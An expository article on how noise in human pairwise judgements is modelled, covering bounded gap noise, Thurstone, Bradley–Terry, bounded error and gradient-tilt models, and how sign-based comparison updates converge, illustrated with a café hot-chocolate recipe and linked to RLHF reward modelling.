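# Noise in Human Pairwise Judgements: Bounded-Noise Models and Sign-Based Learning

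## What does a learner get from a pairwise judgement, and where does noise enter?

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to improve something whose quality nobody can measure directly. A person compares two versions and says which is better, and an algorithm uses the answer to decide what to try next. The idea is older than machine learning. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) give the example of fitting prescription lenses and hearing aids, where the patient repeatedly answers the question "better or worse?". Developers of language models now collect many such judgements to make their systems more helpful and less harmful.

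Two people may disagree about which of two options is better, and one person may answer the same question differently on different days. Theorists often treat this inconsistency as random noise added to a single underlying measure of quality, and many of their proofs assume bounded noise, meaning noise that never exceeds some fixed size. How useful these proofs are in practice depends on how well human inconsistency fits that description.

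### The objective and the oracle

Suppose a café is choosing a recipe for its hot chocolate. The recipe is x, a list of numbers such as the grams of sugar and cocoa. *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values* (Lobanov, Gasnikov and Krasnov, 2024) uses a similar example, in which an AI system adjusts the ingredients of a chocolate bar to one customer's taste. For a language model, x would be its internal weights, or a single setting such as the typical length of a reply.

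The café cares about how dissatisfied its customers are, on average, with recipe x. That quantity is the objective f(x). Lower values are better, and no one observes them. To have some numbers to work with, hold everything but the sugar fixed and suppose that, unknown to the café,

f(x) = (x − 40)² + 100,

where x is grams of sugar per litre. The best recipe has 40 grams. Even there a dissatisfaction of 100 remains, because customers have different tastes.

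The café offers two versions, x and y. The gap between them is f(y) − f(x). With 38 grams against 44 the gap is 116 − 104 = 12, so 38 is the better recipe. A comparison oracle is anything that, shown two options, reports which is better, possibly wrongly; Lobanov and colleagues call it an order oracle. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, write its report as C(x, y), which is +1 if the oracle names x and −1 if it names y. The report is correct when

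C(x, y) = sign(f(y) − f(x)).

The sign discards the size of the gap. A gap of 12 and a gap of 1,200 produce the same answer.

Theorems about such learners lean on a few more terms. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of f at x, one for each ingredient. For a small step of length h in a direction u,

f(x + hu) ≈ f(x) + h⟨∇f(x), u⟩,

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. In the sugar example the gradient is 2(x − 40). At 30 grams it equals −20, so more sugar lowers dissatisfaction. The formula also explains why comparisons are useful at all: if the café compares x with x + hu, a correct answer gives the sign of the slope in direction u, and so says whether a small move that way helps or hurts.

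Smoothness means that the slope changes gradually. A function is L-smooth if

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all x and y, where the double bars measure length. The sugar objective has L = 2, since each extra gram changes the slope by 2. Smoothness lets a learner trust that what it found at one recipe still roughly holds at the next.

Strong convexity means that f curves upwards everywhere, at least as steeply as some fixed parabola:

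f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖x − y‖², with μ > 0.

A strongly convex objective has exactly one lowest point and no flat stretches where a learner could stall. Assuming strong convexity is convenient but often doubtful. Customers might well like hot chocolate either bitter or very sweet and dislike everything between, which would give f two local minima. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) call convexity particularly unrealistic where human preferences are involved, and prove their results without it.

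Convergence means that the recipe x_k, reached after k updates, approaches the best recipe x*:

‖x_k − x*‖ → 0 as k grows.

Without convexity, the learner's usual goal is only to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may be a local minimum rather than the global one.

### Why ask for a comparison and not a score?

Customers can compare two cups without sharing a rating scale. If the café asked them to rate each cup from 1 to 5 instead, one customer might give a 3 to a cup that another would give a 5, and the same customer might grow stricter over an afternoon.

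Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people randomly assigned to either give numbers or compare pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two answers was larger. Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks, which suggests that people don't compare things by first scoring each one privately, since the error rates would then have been similar. For distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers, and the median time was 84 seconds, against 305. For advertising taglines, which have no right answer, the researchers counted disagreements between people instead, and the rates were close, at 29% for direct comparisons and 31% for those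 derived from numbers.

Later studies mostly find that people agree more when they compare items than when they rate them, but the size of the gain varies. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that reaches 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, which could have produced the gap by itself, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The gain was much smaller among the professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), which measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.218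 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, and 0.238 and 0.240 when they simply picked the better of two.

Small studies can make pairwise judgements look more reliable than they are. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight raters gave the same answer 95% of the time when choosing which of two captions fitted its image better. But there were only ten questions, and at least eight were easy because the two captions were about two points or more apart on a five-point scale. As a learner closes in on the best recipe, the versions it compares become more alike, so the questions get harder.

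Comparisons are quicker to make than scores and usually somewhat more consistent, but they are still quite noisy. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, people judging which of two paragraphs had more spelling mistakes got 40% of the comparisons wrong.

### What the answer leaves out

One answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. After T answers the café has seen one of at most 2^T possible records, so it needs at least seven answers to single out one recipe among 100, even if every answer is right. An answer that is right 80% of the time carries at most about 0.28 of a bit, which raises the minimum to roughly 24.

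With a single fixed objective, a learner can find out from comparisons which way is downhill, but not how steep the slope is, however many questions it asks. Multiplying f by any positive number leaves the order of the recipes unchanged, so a perfectly accurate oracle gives the same answers for f as for 2f. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong give a short proof using f(z) = z and f(z) = 2z, whose slopes are 1 and 2. Every correct comparison comes out the same way for both, so no method can estimate the slope well in both cases.

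The café therefore never learns how unhappy its customers are, or whether going from 30 grams to 40 made a large or a trivial difference. It may not notice when progress has stopped. As a partial fix, Tang and colleagues suggest including the current version among the options in each round. If it keeps winning, the proposed changes are not helping.

Losing information about the strength of a preference matters more when an improvement in one place makes something worse in another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that removes a dangerous error from a piece of medical advice and a second that polishes the style of two other replies. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. They prove that no algorithm using only such better-or-worse labels can always pick the model its developer would most prefer. They propose asking people how much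 they would pay for the improvement, and collected over 25,000 judgements of this kind. Labellers reported that these judgements took only 6 to 10% longer per item, but the theory of pairwise learning mostly doesn't use the extra information.

### Rater state and slip

When a customer names the worse recipe, two quite different things may have happened. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong give each its own random variable.

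The first is the rater state, ξ: which person answers, and in what condition. The state selects a version of the objective, f(x, ξ), and the rater judges by that version. The café's own objective is the average over states:

f(x) = E f(x, ξ).

Suppose half the customers are like Ana, whose dissatisfaction is (x − 50)², and half are like Ben, whose dissatisfaction is (x − 30)². The average of the two is (x − 40)² + 100, the objective from before. When asked to choose between 38 and 44 grams, Ana prefers 44 and Ben prefers 38. Average dissatisfaction is lower at 38, so Ana's answer counts as wrong, although she reported her own taste perfectly.

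The second variable, the slip ζ, is randomness in giving the answer itself. Ben may prefer 38 but tap the wrong button, or he may guess between 38 and 39 because he cannot taste the difference. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong mention a person who faces two very similar designs and chooses whichever came first. Each judgement therefore has two random stages. The first draws a rater state, which fixes the ordering the rater would give without a slip, and the second determines whether the answer matches that ordering.

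Repeating the question separates the two, at least in principle. If Ben answers correctly according to his own preferences 80% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. Enough repetition removes his slips almost entirely, but the answers still reflect only Ben's preferences. Asking many different customers does not automatically fix this, because a majority vote counts everyone equally, while the café's objective also weighs how strongly each person feels.

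Moods don't fit neatly into either variable. *Ruppert-Polyak Averaging for Stochastic Order Oracle* (Smirnov, Kazistova et al., 2024) gives mood and biased opinion as reasons to work with f(x, ξ), which makes them part of the rater state. That works for a hungry customer who really does want more sugar for an hour, but less well for a tired customer who has stopped tasting and presses buttons at random, so that the answers follow no ordering. The tiredness is a state, but its effect is a high rate of slips.

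Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for any given pair of responses. With only one label, a sincere minority taste can't be distinguished from a misclick. Theorists therefore have to decide in advance where the randomness enters, and the formal noise models differ mainly in that decision.

### Two uses of the answers

A learner can do two things with comparisons. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect a large stock of labelled pairs. They then fit a reward model, a function r that assigns a score to any response, by choosing r to make

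Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

as large as possible. The sum runs over the stored pairs, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Higher reward is better, so r plays the part of −f. In a last step an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn high scores from r, with no human in the loop. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the stored pairs themselves.

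The other use is to move x directly after each answer. Smirnov and colleagues study a rule of this kind. In the café, the learner would pick a random change to the recipe, make one cup with the change and one with its opposite, ask a customer which is better, and move the recipe a preset distance towards the winner. It would then ask again from the new position. This is a sign update, since the step depends on the sign of the gap but not its size. *Dueling Convex Optimization* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) is an early analysis of this setting, with a learner that sees one noisy win-or-lose bit per pair. Tang and colleagues tried a similar method with people. An image generator produced several variants of a picture, a person ranked them, and the algorithm shifted the numerical code behind the picture accordingly. The variants had to differ enough for a person to see the difference, which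 the mathematics alone would not require.

In direct updating, a wrong answer moves the learner one step in the wrong direction, and the next customers' answers can undo it. But a wrong label in a stored dataset stays there, so the reward model fits it along with the other labels. The language model then trains against that reward model for as long as the developers let it run.

Most of the convergence theorems discussed below concern direct updating, which is an idealisation of how developers usually train language models. One reason developers usually train differently is that direct updating can require too many human judgements. In the guarantee that Tang and colleagues prove, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of adjustable quantities. If a person has to answer in every round, this is practical for a recipe with five ingredients but not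 for a model with billions of weights. Even methods described in terms of direct updating tend to use stored labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, train language models with what they call a comparison oracle, but no person answers it. Instead, the algorithm makes a small random change to the model's weights and checks whether the change makes the preferred response in a stored pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Human noise entered earlier, when somebody labelled the pair, and the oracle repeats that label every time the algorithm consults it.

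## How can a noisy judgement be written as a disturbed objective?

Theorists model an inconsistent rater by disturbing the gap in the objective f between two options, the rater's own version of f, its slope, or the answer itself. Six models are common. Three of them include a bound, but each bounds a different quantity, so a theorem about "bounded noise" in one paper may not cover the raters in another.

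All six assume that an objective f exists. The café has one because it chose average dissatisfaction as its objective. But *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) points out that problems built on human preferences may have no such function. For example, nobody has a formula for how good a chatbot's reply is. In that case, f is just a score that would explain most of the raters' choices, and "noise" means the choices that score doesn't explain.

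### An error added to the gap

Lobanov and colleagues write the oracle's answer as

φ(x, y) = sign[f(x) − f(y) + δ(x, y)], with |δ(x, y)| ≤ Δ.

They subtract in the opposite order from Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, so here +1 means that y is better. Their example is someone tasting two very similar chocolates. Under bounded gap noise, the taster compares the true values, but a small error δ enters the difference before its sign is taken.

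If the gap is larger than Δ, no permitted δ can reverse the sign, so the answer is always right. If the gap is smaller, the answer can be right or wrong, depending on δ. Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, start with a threshold like Δ. In their model, people compare two values correctly when the values are far enough apart, and unpredictably when they are not. The paper connects this threshold to the just noticeable difference in psychology, which is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect.

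The just noticeable difference only roughly fits the café example, because it concerns the stimulus, here sugar, and grows with intensity. Suppose a customer needs 10% more sugar to notice a change. She can't tell 40 grams from 43, where the gap in f is 9, or 60 from 65, where the gap is 225. A Δ that covers both cases must be at least 225, which would permit errors on almost every question near the best recipe. Ajtai and colleagues get a constant threshold by measuring stimuli on a logarithmic scale. That works for judging which of two weights is heavier, but one noticeable step in sugar can change dissatisfaction a lot or hardly at all.

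The bound also allows δ to be either random or fixed. In their simulations, Lobanov and colleagues used the fixed function δ(x, y) = Δ · cos x · sin y, so repeating a question gives the same error. Because this formula treats x and y differently, swapping the two options can change the winner. Bounded gap noise can also produce preferences that don't fit any fixed ranking. If neighbouring options differ by no more than Δ, a rater may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

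Chervonenkis, Krasnov and colleagues (2024), in *Nesterov's method of dichotomy via Order Oracle*, applied the model to a person choosing a sweet-and-sour drink, and named mood swings as one source of noise. They varied the sugar and citric acid, and ended each line of questions when the person could no longer say which drink was better. Twenty comparisons reduced the search area to a sixteenth of its original size. The pairs at which the person could no longer choose give a rough measure of the threshold, but they don't show that answers were reliable above it. A mood swing could easily reverse someone's preference between two drinks that taste very different.

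### Two options in one mood

A rater state can be written into the formula without any δ:

φ(x, y, ξ) = sign[f(x, ξ) − f(y, ξ)].

Lobanov and colleagues motivate this version with the example of a chocolate that should suit a group of people on average, where ξ is whichever member happens to be tasting. It requires no bound, so Ana may disagree with the café's average objective by any amount.

Since the same ξ appears in both terms, some moods have no effect. Suppose a tired customer with average tastes finds everything worse by 30 points. Dissatisfaction with the 38-gram recipe rises from 104 to 134, and with the 44-gram recipe from 116 to 146. The difference is still 12, and the customer still picks 38. In general,

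[f(x) + m] − [f(y) + m] = f(x) − f(y)

for any shift m. A mood that doubles every dissatisfaction doesn't change the answer either, and nor does any other mood that keeps the recipes in the same order. To produce a wrong answer a mood has to reorder them, as hunger does if it makes people want more sugar.

The cancellation fails when the customer judges the two cups in different moods. If she scores the 38-gram recipe 134 on the bad day, then scores the 44-gram recipe 116 on a normal day, she will judge the 44-gram recipe better. This can happen whenever researchers collect scores one at a time and turn them into comparisons afterwards. It may partly explain why direct comparisons were more accurate in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

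Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025), in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, use a formula that covers both situations:

φ(x, y, ξ) = sign[f(x, ξ_x) − f(y, ξ_y)].

The two states, ξ_x and ξ_y, can represent different decision makers and their random conditions, and they may depend on each other. A common mood shift cancels completely if the states are always equal, and not at all if they are independent.

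### A separate disturbance for each option

The oldest of the six models gives each option its own error. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered how people judge things like samples of handwriting. Because observers contradict themselves about the same pair from one occasion to the next, he concluded that the impression each sample makes must fluctuate.

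In the notation used here, the rater compares f(x) + e_x with f(y) + e_y. The errors follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_x and σ_y and correlation r. (From here on σ is a standard deviation, not the S-shaped curve used for reward models.) The difference between the two errors is again normal, with variance

s² = σ_x² + σ_y² − 2rσ_xσ_y.

Write t for the gap f(y) − f(x). The rater picks x when e_x − e_y is less than t, so

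P(x wins) = Φ(t/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the simplest case the two errors are independent and equally large, and s = √2 · σ, or about 1.41σ.

Mood affects the judgement through the correlation r. Thurstone noted that a generous mood makes both samples look better than usual, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because when one sample looks unusually fine, the other looks worse. With a gap of 0.3 and σ = 1 for both options, the better one wins 58% of the time when r = 0, 75% when r = 0.9, and 56% when r = −0.9. As r approaches 1, the errors disappear, again because a common mood cancels out.

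Thurstone spaced the scale for a single observer so that the observer's impressions are normally distributed by definition. For a group, normality is an assumption, which he thought safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices". The café's customers are split in this way, since half are like Ana and half are like Ben.

Thurstone's errors have no maximum size, although very large ones are rare. Kornilov and colleagues assume even less, requiring only that the average of |f(x, ξ) − f(x)|^κ stays below some fixed number for some 1 < κ ≤ 2. With κ = 2 this is called bounded variance, which, unlike bounded noise, does not limit the size of any single error.

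### A random tilt

Smirnov and colleagues, who brought up mood and biased opinion as reasons to work with f(x, ξ), go on to assume a simpler kind of noise:

∇f(x, ξ) = ∇f(x) + ξ, with ‖ξ‖ < Δ.

Here ξ is no longer just a label for a person in some condition. It is a list of numbers, one per ingredient, which the rater's state adds to the slope of f. If two functions have slopes that differ by the same ξ everywhere, the functions themselves differ by a linear term and a constant:

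f(x, ξ) = f(x) + ⟨ξ, x⟩ + c(ξ).

The constant c(ξ) is the same for both cups, so it cancels like the tired customer's 30 points. The rater in effect judges by f(x) + ⟨ξ, x⟩, which is the café's objective plus a random linear term.

Ana and Ben fit this model exactly. Ana's dissatisfaction (x − 50)² equals f(x) − 20x + 800, and Ben's (x − 30)² equals f(x) + 20x − 800. Their tilts are −20 and +20, so the model holds for any Δ above 20.

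The tilt changes the gap that the rater perceives to

f(y) − f(x) + ⟨ξ, y − x⟩,

and the extra term is smaller than Δ‖y − x‖. Bounded gradient noise is therefore a kind of bounded gap noise whose limit is proportional to the distance between the options. When Ana chooses between 38 and 44 grams, the true gap is 12 and the extra term is −20 × 6 = −120. She perceives a gap of −108 and picks 44.

Bringing the two cups closer together shrinks the disturbance and the gap at about the same rate. For small changes to the recipe, a wrong answer is therefore possible only where the slope of f is no steeper than the tilt. The café's slope is 2(x − 40), which exceeds 20 in size below 30 grams and above 50, so Ana and Ben agree there about which way to go. Between 30 and 50 they always disagree, so one of them is always wrong. If the gap error instead has a fixed limit Δ, the gap between two cups falls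 below the threshold whenever they are close enough together, however steep the slope.

A tilt can describe only a narrow range of moods. It can make a customer want more sugar for an hour, but it can't make her fussier, because a fussier customer with dissatisfaction 2(x − 40)² has a slope that differs from the café's by 2(x − 40), which is not constant. It also can't describe someone who has stopped tasting and is guessing. For their main theorem, Smirnov and colleagues also assume that the tilts are independent from one answer to the next and equally likely in every direction. Independence rules out a bad afternoon that affects twenty answers in a row. A café where 70% of customers are like Ana and the rest are like Ben would violate the symmetry assumption, because the best average recipe would have 44 grams, and relative to it 70% of the tilts would be −12 and 30% would be +28.

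### Putting the noise in the answer

The remaining two models skip the rater's perceptions and specify only how often the answer is correct. Under bounded error,

P(C(x, y) = sign(f(y) − f(x))) ≥ p, with p > 1/2,

for every pair with different values, however close they are. This suits a rater who always knows which option is better but sometimes taps the wrong button. Saha and colleagues use it in their analysis of duelling optimisation.

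Neither bounded error nor bounded gap noise implies the other. A rater who is always wrong on a close pair can satisfy bounded gap noise but not bounded error. The reverse is true of a rater who occasionally misjudges an obvious pair.

As with Ben's slips, a majority vote over repeated answers removes these errors. Chen and colleagues note that this requires the rater state to stay the same. The number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(p − 1/2)². For a majority that is right 95% of the time, the learner needs about 65 answers if p = 0.6 and about 270 if p = 0.55.

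Kornilov and colleagues object that bounded error is unrealistic near the best recipe, where the gaps are tiny. They prove that the chance of a wrong answer is at most σ/|f(x) − f(y)|, and conclude that the assumption must fail when the gap is small. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because an upper bound above one half allows frequent errors but doesn't show that they occur. The conclusion is correct for Thurstone's model, though. There the chance of a correct answer, Φ(t/s), falls to one half as the gap t goes to zero, so no fixed p above one half can hold for all pairs.

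The alternative is a smooth link, which lets accuracy depend on the gap:

P(x wins) = F(f(y) − f(x)).

F is a smooth increasing curve with F(0) = 1/2. Thurstone's model is one example, with F(t) = Φ(t/s). The best-known one is the Bradley–Terry model,

F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

which is the S-shaped curve that developers use when they fit reward models, with reward in place of −f. The entry *Paired comparison model*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gets from one to the other by replacing the normal curve with the logistic one.

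Bradley–Terry can also be derived from errors on each option, as *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) notes with reference to a 1977 result by Yellott. Suppose the rater compares f(x) + Γ with f(y) + Γ′, where Γ and Γ′ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, P(Γ ≤ z) = exp(−e^(−z)). The rater picks x when Γ < t + Γ′. For a given Γ′ this has probability exp(−e^(−t)U), with U = e^(−Γ′). U follows the standard exponential distribution, and averaging over it gives

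P(x wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) reports Thompson and Singh's 1967 explanation of why a person's errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. They treat a sensation as built from many small stimuli. If the person averages the stimuli, the result is approximately normal and choices follow Thurstone's model. If only the strongest stimulus counts, as when a customer judges a drink by its most annoying feature, the result is often Gumbel, and choices then follow Bradley–Terry.

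However, a good fit reveals little about the annotator's psychology. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the formula by giving the annotator a separate bias towards each of two replies and assuming that the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. The paper also notes that the same formula follows if the annotator scores without error and the performance itself varies. Choice frequencies alone therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

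Chen and colleagues combine a smooth link with rater states by applying F to each rater's own gap. But a population of Bradley–Terry raters generally does not behave like a single Bradley–Terry rater with the average objective. Between 38 and 44 grams, Ben's gap is 132 and Ana's is −108, so Ben almost certainly picks 38, Ana almost certainly picks 44, and 38 wins half the time. Putting their average gap of 12 into the Bradley–Terry formula instead gives 38 a probability of 99.999%.

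### One gap under three models

Take a pair with a gap of 0.3, in units where Δ and σ are both 1. If δ is uniform on [−1, 1], x wins when δ is below 0.3, and the three calculations are:

- bounded gap noise: (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65
- Thurstone: Φ(0.3/√2) = Φ(0.212) ≈ 0.58
- Bradley–Terry: 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57

At a gap of 1.5, which is above Δ, a rater with bounded gap noise never gives a wrong answer. A Thurstone rater errs about 14% of the time and a Bradley–Terry rater about 18%.

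Part of this difference comes from units, because the uniform error happens to be less spread out than the other two. Chen and colleagues measure a rater's sensitivity to small gaps by the slope of F at zero, which is 0.5 for the uniform error, 0.28 for Thurstone and 0.25 for Bradley–Terry. Nobody can measure this slope separately from f, since doubling f and stretching F to match leaves every probability unchanged, so it is fair to rescale the models until their slopes agree.

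| Model | Correct at gap 0.3 | Correct at gap 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded gap noise, δ uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Thurstone, σ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Thurstone, rescaled to slope 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Bradley–Terry, rescaled to slope 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

After rescaling, the models are practically identical for close pairs, so it would take a huge number of answers to tell them apart there. Their predictions still differ for pairs where one option is clearly better. A researcher can therefore test whether human noise is bounded in the sense of Lobanov and colleagues by counting how often people get these easy pairs wrong.

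### What each bound limits

In the café example, a bound on gap noise is measured in dissatisfaction points, and a bound on gradient noise in points per gram of sugar. Bounded error limits a probability, which has no units. None of these bounds can be derived from the others without further assumptions, and what each guarantees about the final recipe is a separate question.

The models also differ in whether repeating a question helps. Repetition removes an error only if the error is drawn anew each time and the correct answer is more likely than the wrong one.

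| Model | What the noise disturbs | What is bounded | Does repeating the question help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded gap noise | The gap, by δ(x, y) | Size of δ, at most Δ | Not if δ is fixed for each pair; yes if δ is random and symmetric around zero |
| One rater state for both options | The rater's version of f | Nothing | Not with the same rater in the same state; with new raters it reveals the majority's preference |
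| Separate disturbance for each option (Thurstone) | Each option's perceived value | Nothing; the variance is finite | Yes, if both disturbances are new each time |
| Bounded gradient noise | The slope of f, by a constant tilt | Length of the tilt, below Δ | Not with the same tilt; with new raters yes, if tilts are symmetric and some are small |
| Bounded error | The answer | Chance of a wrong answer, at most 1 − p | Yes, if the rater state stays the same |
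| Smooth link (such as Bradley–Terry) | The answer, more often for close pairs | Nothing | Yes, but close pairs need many more repeats |

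## How does an update that sees only the winner work, and how precise can it get?

Suppose the café uses the sign update to adjust two ingredients, sugar and cocoa. In each round the learner

1. draws a random direction e of length 1, with every direction equally likely;
2. asks one customer to compare the recipes x + γe and x − γe, where γ is a small probe distance;
3. moves the recipe a distance η towards the winner.

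In the notation of the comparison oracle,

x_{k+1} = x_k + η · C(x_k + γe, x_k − γe) · e.

Saha and colleagues built their method on this step. Lobanov and colleagues analyse it with a fresh rater state for each comparison, as do Smirnov and colleagues.

Suppose the gradient at the current recipe is (−4, 3), so more sugar and less cocoa would both help. The learner happens to draw e = (0.8, 0.6), which adds more of both. The slope in that direction is −4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = −1.4, so the cup with more of both wins. With η = 0.1, the café adds 0.08 grams of sugar and 0.06 grams of cocoa. Adding cocoa was a mistake, but dissatisfaction still falls by about 0.14. A step of the same length in the steepest downhill direction, (0.8, −0.6), would have lowered it by about 0.5.

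Placing the two cups on opposite sides of the current recipe matters. In the example with sugar alone, the current recipe has 39 grams and the best one has 40. If the café compares 44 grams with 34, the values of (x − 40)² are 16 and 36, so 44 wins and the recipe correctly moves up. If it compares a changed cup with the current one instead, 39 grams beats both 44 and 34, so the indicated direction depends only on which change the learner happened to try. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) uses this one-sided comparison and also evaluates the two options under separate random draws, so a shared mood no longer cancels out.

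### Why random directions lead downhill

Most random directions point largely sideways, but the sideways parts cancel on average. Let g be the gradient, and suppose for now that the customer's answer always matches the sign of the slope along e. Saha and colleagues prove that

E[sign(⟨g, e⟩) e] = E|e₁| · g/‖g‖,

where e₁ is the first entry of e. The learner steps in the opposite direction, so its average step points straight downhill and has length η · E|e₁|.

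This is because each direction e has a mirror image with the same part along g and the opposite part sideways. The two are equally likely, and they have the same sign because ⟨g, e⟩ depends only on the part along g. When the two steps are added, the sideways parts cancel, leaving the part along g. Its average size is the average of |⟨g, e⟩|/‖g‖, which equals E|e₁| because all directions are equally likely.

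With two ingredients, e = (cos θ, sin θ) for a random angle θ, and

E|e₁| = (1/2π) ∫ |cos θ| dθ = 2/π ≈ 0.64,

where θ runs over the full circle. So on average about 64% of each step is progress. With three ingredients the figure is 50%, with 100 it is 8%, and with a billion adjustable weights it is about 0.0025%.

Lobanov and colleagues write this length as c/√d, where d is the number of ingredients, and show only that c lies between 1/20 and 1. Smirnov and colleagues call c unknown, but it has an exact formula,

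c = √d · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d + 1)/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It equals 1 for one ingredient and 0.90 for two, and falls towards 0.80 as d grows.

The formula divides g by its own length, so the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one. This lack of information about steepness causes trouble near the target, where the steps should get shorter.

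### How far apart should the two cups be?

The customer tastes two cups that are 2γ apart, and f can bend between them. If f is L-smooth, then

|f(x + γe) − f(x − γe) − 2γ⟨∇f(x), e⟩| ≤ Lγ².

The answer therefore matches the sign of the slope whenever |⟨∇f(x), e⟩| is larger than Lγ/2. The condition fails if e is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, because the slope along e is then close to zero, so some directions fall outside the guarantee however small γ is.

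Saha and colleagues allow for this. They prove that the answer matches except with probability at most

3q √(log(1/q)), where q = √d · Lγ/‖∇f(x)‖,

and they choose γ small enough to make this negligible.

Lobanov and colleagues instead state the match as an equality that always holds when γ = ‖∇f(x, ξ)‖/(√d · L). Then q = 1, so log(1/q) = 0 and the formula gives a failure probability of zero. But the formula's derivation is not valid for q that large. When q = 1, the expression one line earlier in their proof gives only the trivial bound of 1.

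A small example shows that the equality is false. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + x₂ + ½ min(x₁, 0)²

at the point (0, 0), where L = 1 and the gradient is (0.1, 1). The prescribed γ is about 0.71. For e = (1, 0) the slope is 0.1, so the cup at −γe should win. But f is 0.07 at γe and 0.18 at −γe, because the curve turns upwards on the left, and the cup at γe wins. About 6% of directions give the wrong sign here. For two ingredients in general, the prescribed γ leaves 23% of directions outside the guarantee, and a γ ten times smaller leaves 2%.

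The prescription also can't be followed, because it depends on the length of the customer's gradient, which comparisons don't reveal. Saha and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a target accuracy ε in advance. As long as f(x) is more than ε above its minimum, convexity implies that the gradient is longer than ε/‖x − x*‖, so they can choose γ using an upper limit on the starting distance. They still need to know L, as *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* points out.

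The mistake probably has little effect on the theorems that rest on the lemma. For a quadratic objective such as the café's, the bends on the two sides cancel exactly and any γ works. For other objectives, a customer with a tilt ξ still has a gradient of about ξ at the best recipe, so a fixed small γ gives the right sign for most customers and directions. A fixed γ can leave the final recipe slightly off, which the learner can correct by shrinking γ over time. As γ shrinks, though, people may no longer be able to taste the difference between the cups.

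### Precision with one consistent objective

Suppose first that every answer is correct for the café's own f. Far from the target, the sign update makes steady progress. Close to it, steps of a fixed length start to overshoot. If f curves equally in all directions and the recipe is at distance r from the best one, then

E‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² = r² − 2ηr · E|e₁| + η².

The distance r shrinks on average only while it is greater than η/(2E|e₁|), which is about 0.8η for two ingredients and 6η for 100. Once r falls to that level, the recipe wanders around the target.

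Since the learner can't tell when it has reached this stage, Saha and colleagues add a second comparison to each round, between the new recipe and the best so far. The number of comparisons they need to come within ε of the minimum is proportional to d/ε. For strongly convex objectives, they run the method in phases with progressively shorter steps, and the number grows only like d · log(1/ε), so each further decimal place takes about the same number of comparisons.

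The method in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) does better still, matching the speed of accelerated methods that use exact function values, up to logarithmic factors. It also works when some answers are wrong, as long as each answer is correct with a known probability above one half.

One-bit answers can therefore give very high precision when there is a single objective to uncover. Saha and colleagues handle slips by repeating each question until a confidence interval for the winning share excludes one half, which doesn't require knowing the error rate beforehand. But repeating a question to Ana reveals only her own taste, not the average taste, so rater states need a different argument.

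### Why symmetric noise leaves the target in place

Under bounded gradient noise, each customer judges by the gradient ∇f(x) + ξ. The direction lemma applies to that customer's gradient, so the average step is

−η · (c/√d) · E[(∇f(x) + ξ)/‖∇f(x) + ξ‖].

At the best recipe, ∇f(x) is zero, and only the average of ξ/‖ξ‖ remains. If tilts ξ and −ξ are equally likely, they cancel out and that average is also zero. Smirnov and colleagues prove that everywhere else the average step points partly downhill.

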